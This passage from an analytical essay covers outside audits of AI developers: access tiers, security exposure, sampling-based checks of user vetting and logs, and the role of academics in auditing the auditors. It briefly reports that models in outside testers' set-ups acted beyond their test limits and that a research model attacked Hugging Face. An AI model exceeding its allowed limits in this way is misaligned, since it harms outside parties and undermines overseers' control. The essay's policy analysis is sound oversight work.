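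The rule also has to cover cases where the auditor can't decide. If an inconclusive audit counts as a pass, a developer can improve its chances by giving the auditor less access. Apollo's complaint shows that this worry is plausible. Wider access to the model should therefore wait until an auditor confirms the claim, and the developer should bear the burden of the delay because it controls the auditor's access. This would be hard on a developer whose auditor was slow or incompetent, so the rule would need a time limit and a right to appeal to a second auditor.

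Publication terms can also defeat the purpose of an audit. Since Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, the public could learn about a problem with a new model only after its release. The board committee would hear earlier, but it would have to act on the findings without outside pressure, perhaps with a commercial launch already scheduled.

### The exposure an audit adds

Each audit creates another small access tier, usually the deepest one. Six people from Apollo working full-time for four months would spend about 104 person-weeks inside OpenAI, nearly four times as many as METR's team had at Anthropic. They will see training data, unreleased models and the records of the systems meant to catch misbehaviour, all of which would be useful to a spy.

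The assessors work on the premises, and Transluce will use devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security and conflicts of interest. These measures guard against theft, but the screening also gives the developer a say over who audits it. An outside body could do the screening instead and tell the developer only that a person had passed.

Even an honest auditor can carry knowledge from one developer to a competitor. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October, and OpenAI announced its agreement with METR 18 days later. Anthropic had just redacted a report to keep information from other developers, and METR's staff knew what had been redacted. Nothing suggests that anyone passed it on. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosures of conflicts, and METR could send different people to each company. A long cooling-off period for whole organisations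 would be impractical because very few can do this work.

The larger danger comes from running the models. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the set-ups of two outside testers had let its models act beyond the limits of their tests. An embedded assessor who reads transcripts and interviews engineers creates no such risk. METR had extensive access to information at Anthropic but ran no experiments with unreleased models, so its work could hardly have caused another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. METR's assessment at OpenAI includes experiments to draw out bad behaviour, which need a properly sealed sandbox.

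It therefore makes more sense to assess the risk of each audit activity than of audits in general. A developer that refuses to let outsiders run a hacking test with the filters off may still have no good security reason to refuse them an interview.

### Auditing the gatekeeper

The four assessments at OpenAI focus on how models behave during training and internal use. None of the announced questions is about who gets into Daybreak or the biology programme, how OpenAI checks them, or whether its logs would reveal a stolen account. This gap is surprising because access tiers depend on those things.

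It would also be one of the easier audits to carry out, because the auditor would not need the weights, the training data or a dangerous version of the model. The auditor would mainly recheck a sample of approved applications by calling the institution, confirming the named person's job and comparing the stated purpose with the evidence. The auditor could also check whether people who left an organisation lost their access, and whether a staged account theft set off an alarm.

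A modest sample says a good deal. If a share p of approvals are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen approvals all turn out to be sound is

(1 − p)^n

If 5% of approvals were wrong, a random sample of 59 would contain no mistakes just under 5% of the time. An auditor who checked 59 approvals and found no mistakes could therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 were wrong. Lowering that limit to one in 100 would take 299 approvals, again with no mistakes. For a tier of 25 or 75 users, the auditor could check everyone.

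This measures mistakes in vetting, not how many approved users will cause harm, since a genuine working biologist can still misuse a model. But it would have cleared up OpenAI's August episode, in which the company removed access from some verified researchers and never explained the error. An auditor could have counted the accounts and determined how many had been approved without a proper check, without naming any users.

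Logs are more sensitive because they contain customers' work. A security firm's prompts, for example, may describe unfixed holes in a bank's systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. To answer most questions about logging, the auditor would need to know only that a record exists, when the monitor flagged it, and how soon somebody looked at it.

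The same audit should cover refusals. A developer that rejected every foreign university would have a very low rate of wrong approvals. Sampling rejected applications would show whether the developer had kept that rate low by turning away people with good reasons to apply. Such rejections matter far more to academics than to the developer's security team.

### What academics can add

Academics who use a public model don't have to show anyone their results before publication. They may break the developer's terms of use, as many have, but they haven't signed a confidentiality agreement. The exception in OpenAI's 2025 contracts gave testers a similar freedom for research on public versions. Outsiders are freest to publish about models already on the market and least free to publish about unreleased models, which only contracted auditors can study.

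METR's assessment illustrates what researchers can miss without data on internal models. The scores of Anthropic's internal models contradict the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view. An academic using only public data would have been free to publish the full analysis, but could have reached the wrong conclusion.

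Academics do have less incentive to soften their findings. METR admitted, after its investigation at OpenAI, that the risk of discouraging future invitations had influenced how it drafted the report, and Transluce still has to settle the details of its second assessment with the company it is now assessing. A professor with a permanent post and no wish to be invited back is freer to be blunt. This advantage shrinks if the professor's laboratory relies on free credits from the developer, or if the doctoral students hope to work for that developer.

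Under the EU Code, a university team that qualified as an independent evaluator could get free access to a released model with reduced safeguards, and a signatory could normally delay the team's results by no more than 30 working days. Developers write the criteria for choosing evaluators, so the Code's value to universities depends on those criteria. The Code also covers only models that are on the market, so it would not have helped anyone study the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

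For unreleased models, academics could check the auditors. After METR had finished, two or three professors could have spent a week at Anthropic reading the redacted evidence, then published only their judgement of whether that evidence supported METR's conclusions. Anthropic would have revealed nothing more to its competitors, and readers would not have had to rely on one organisation's word. Many universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication, so the agreement would have to guarantee that the professors could publish their judgement even if it was negative.
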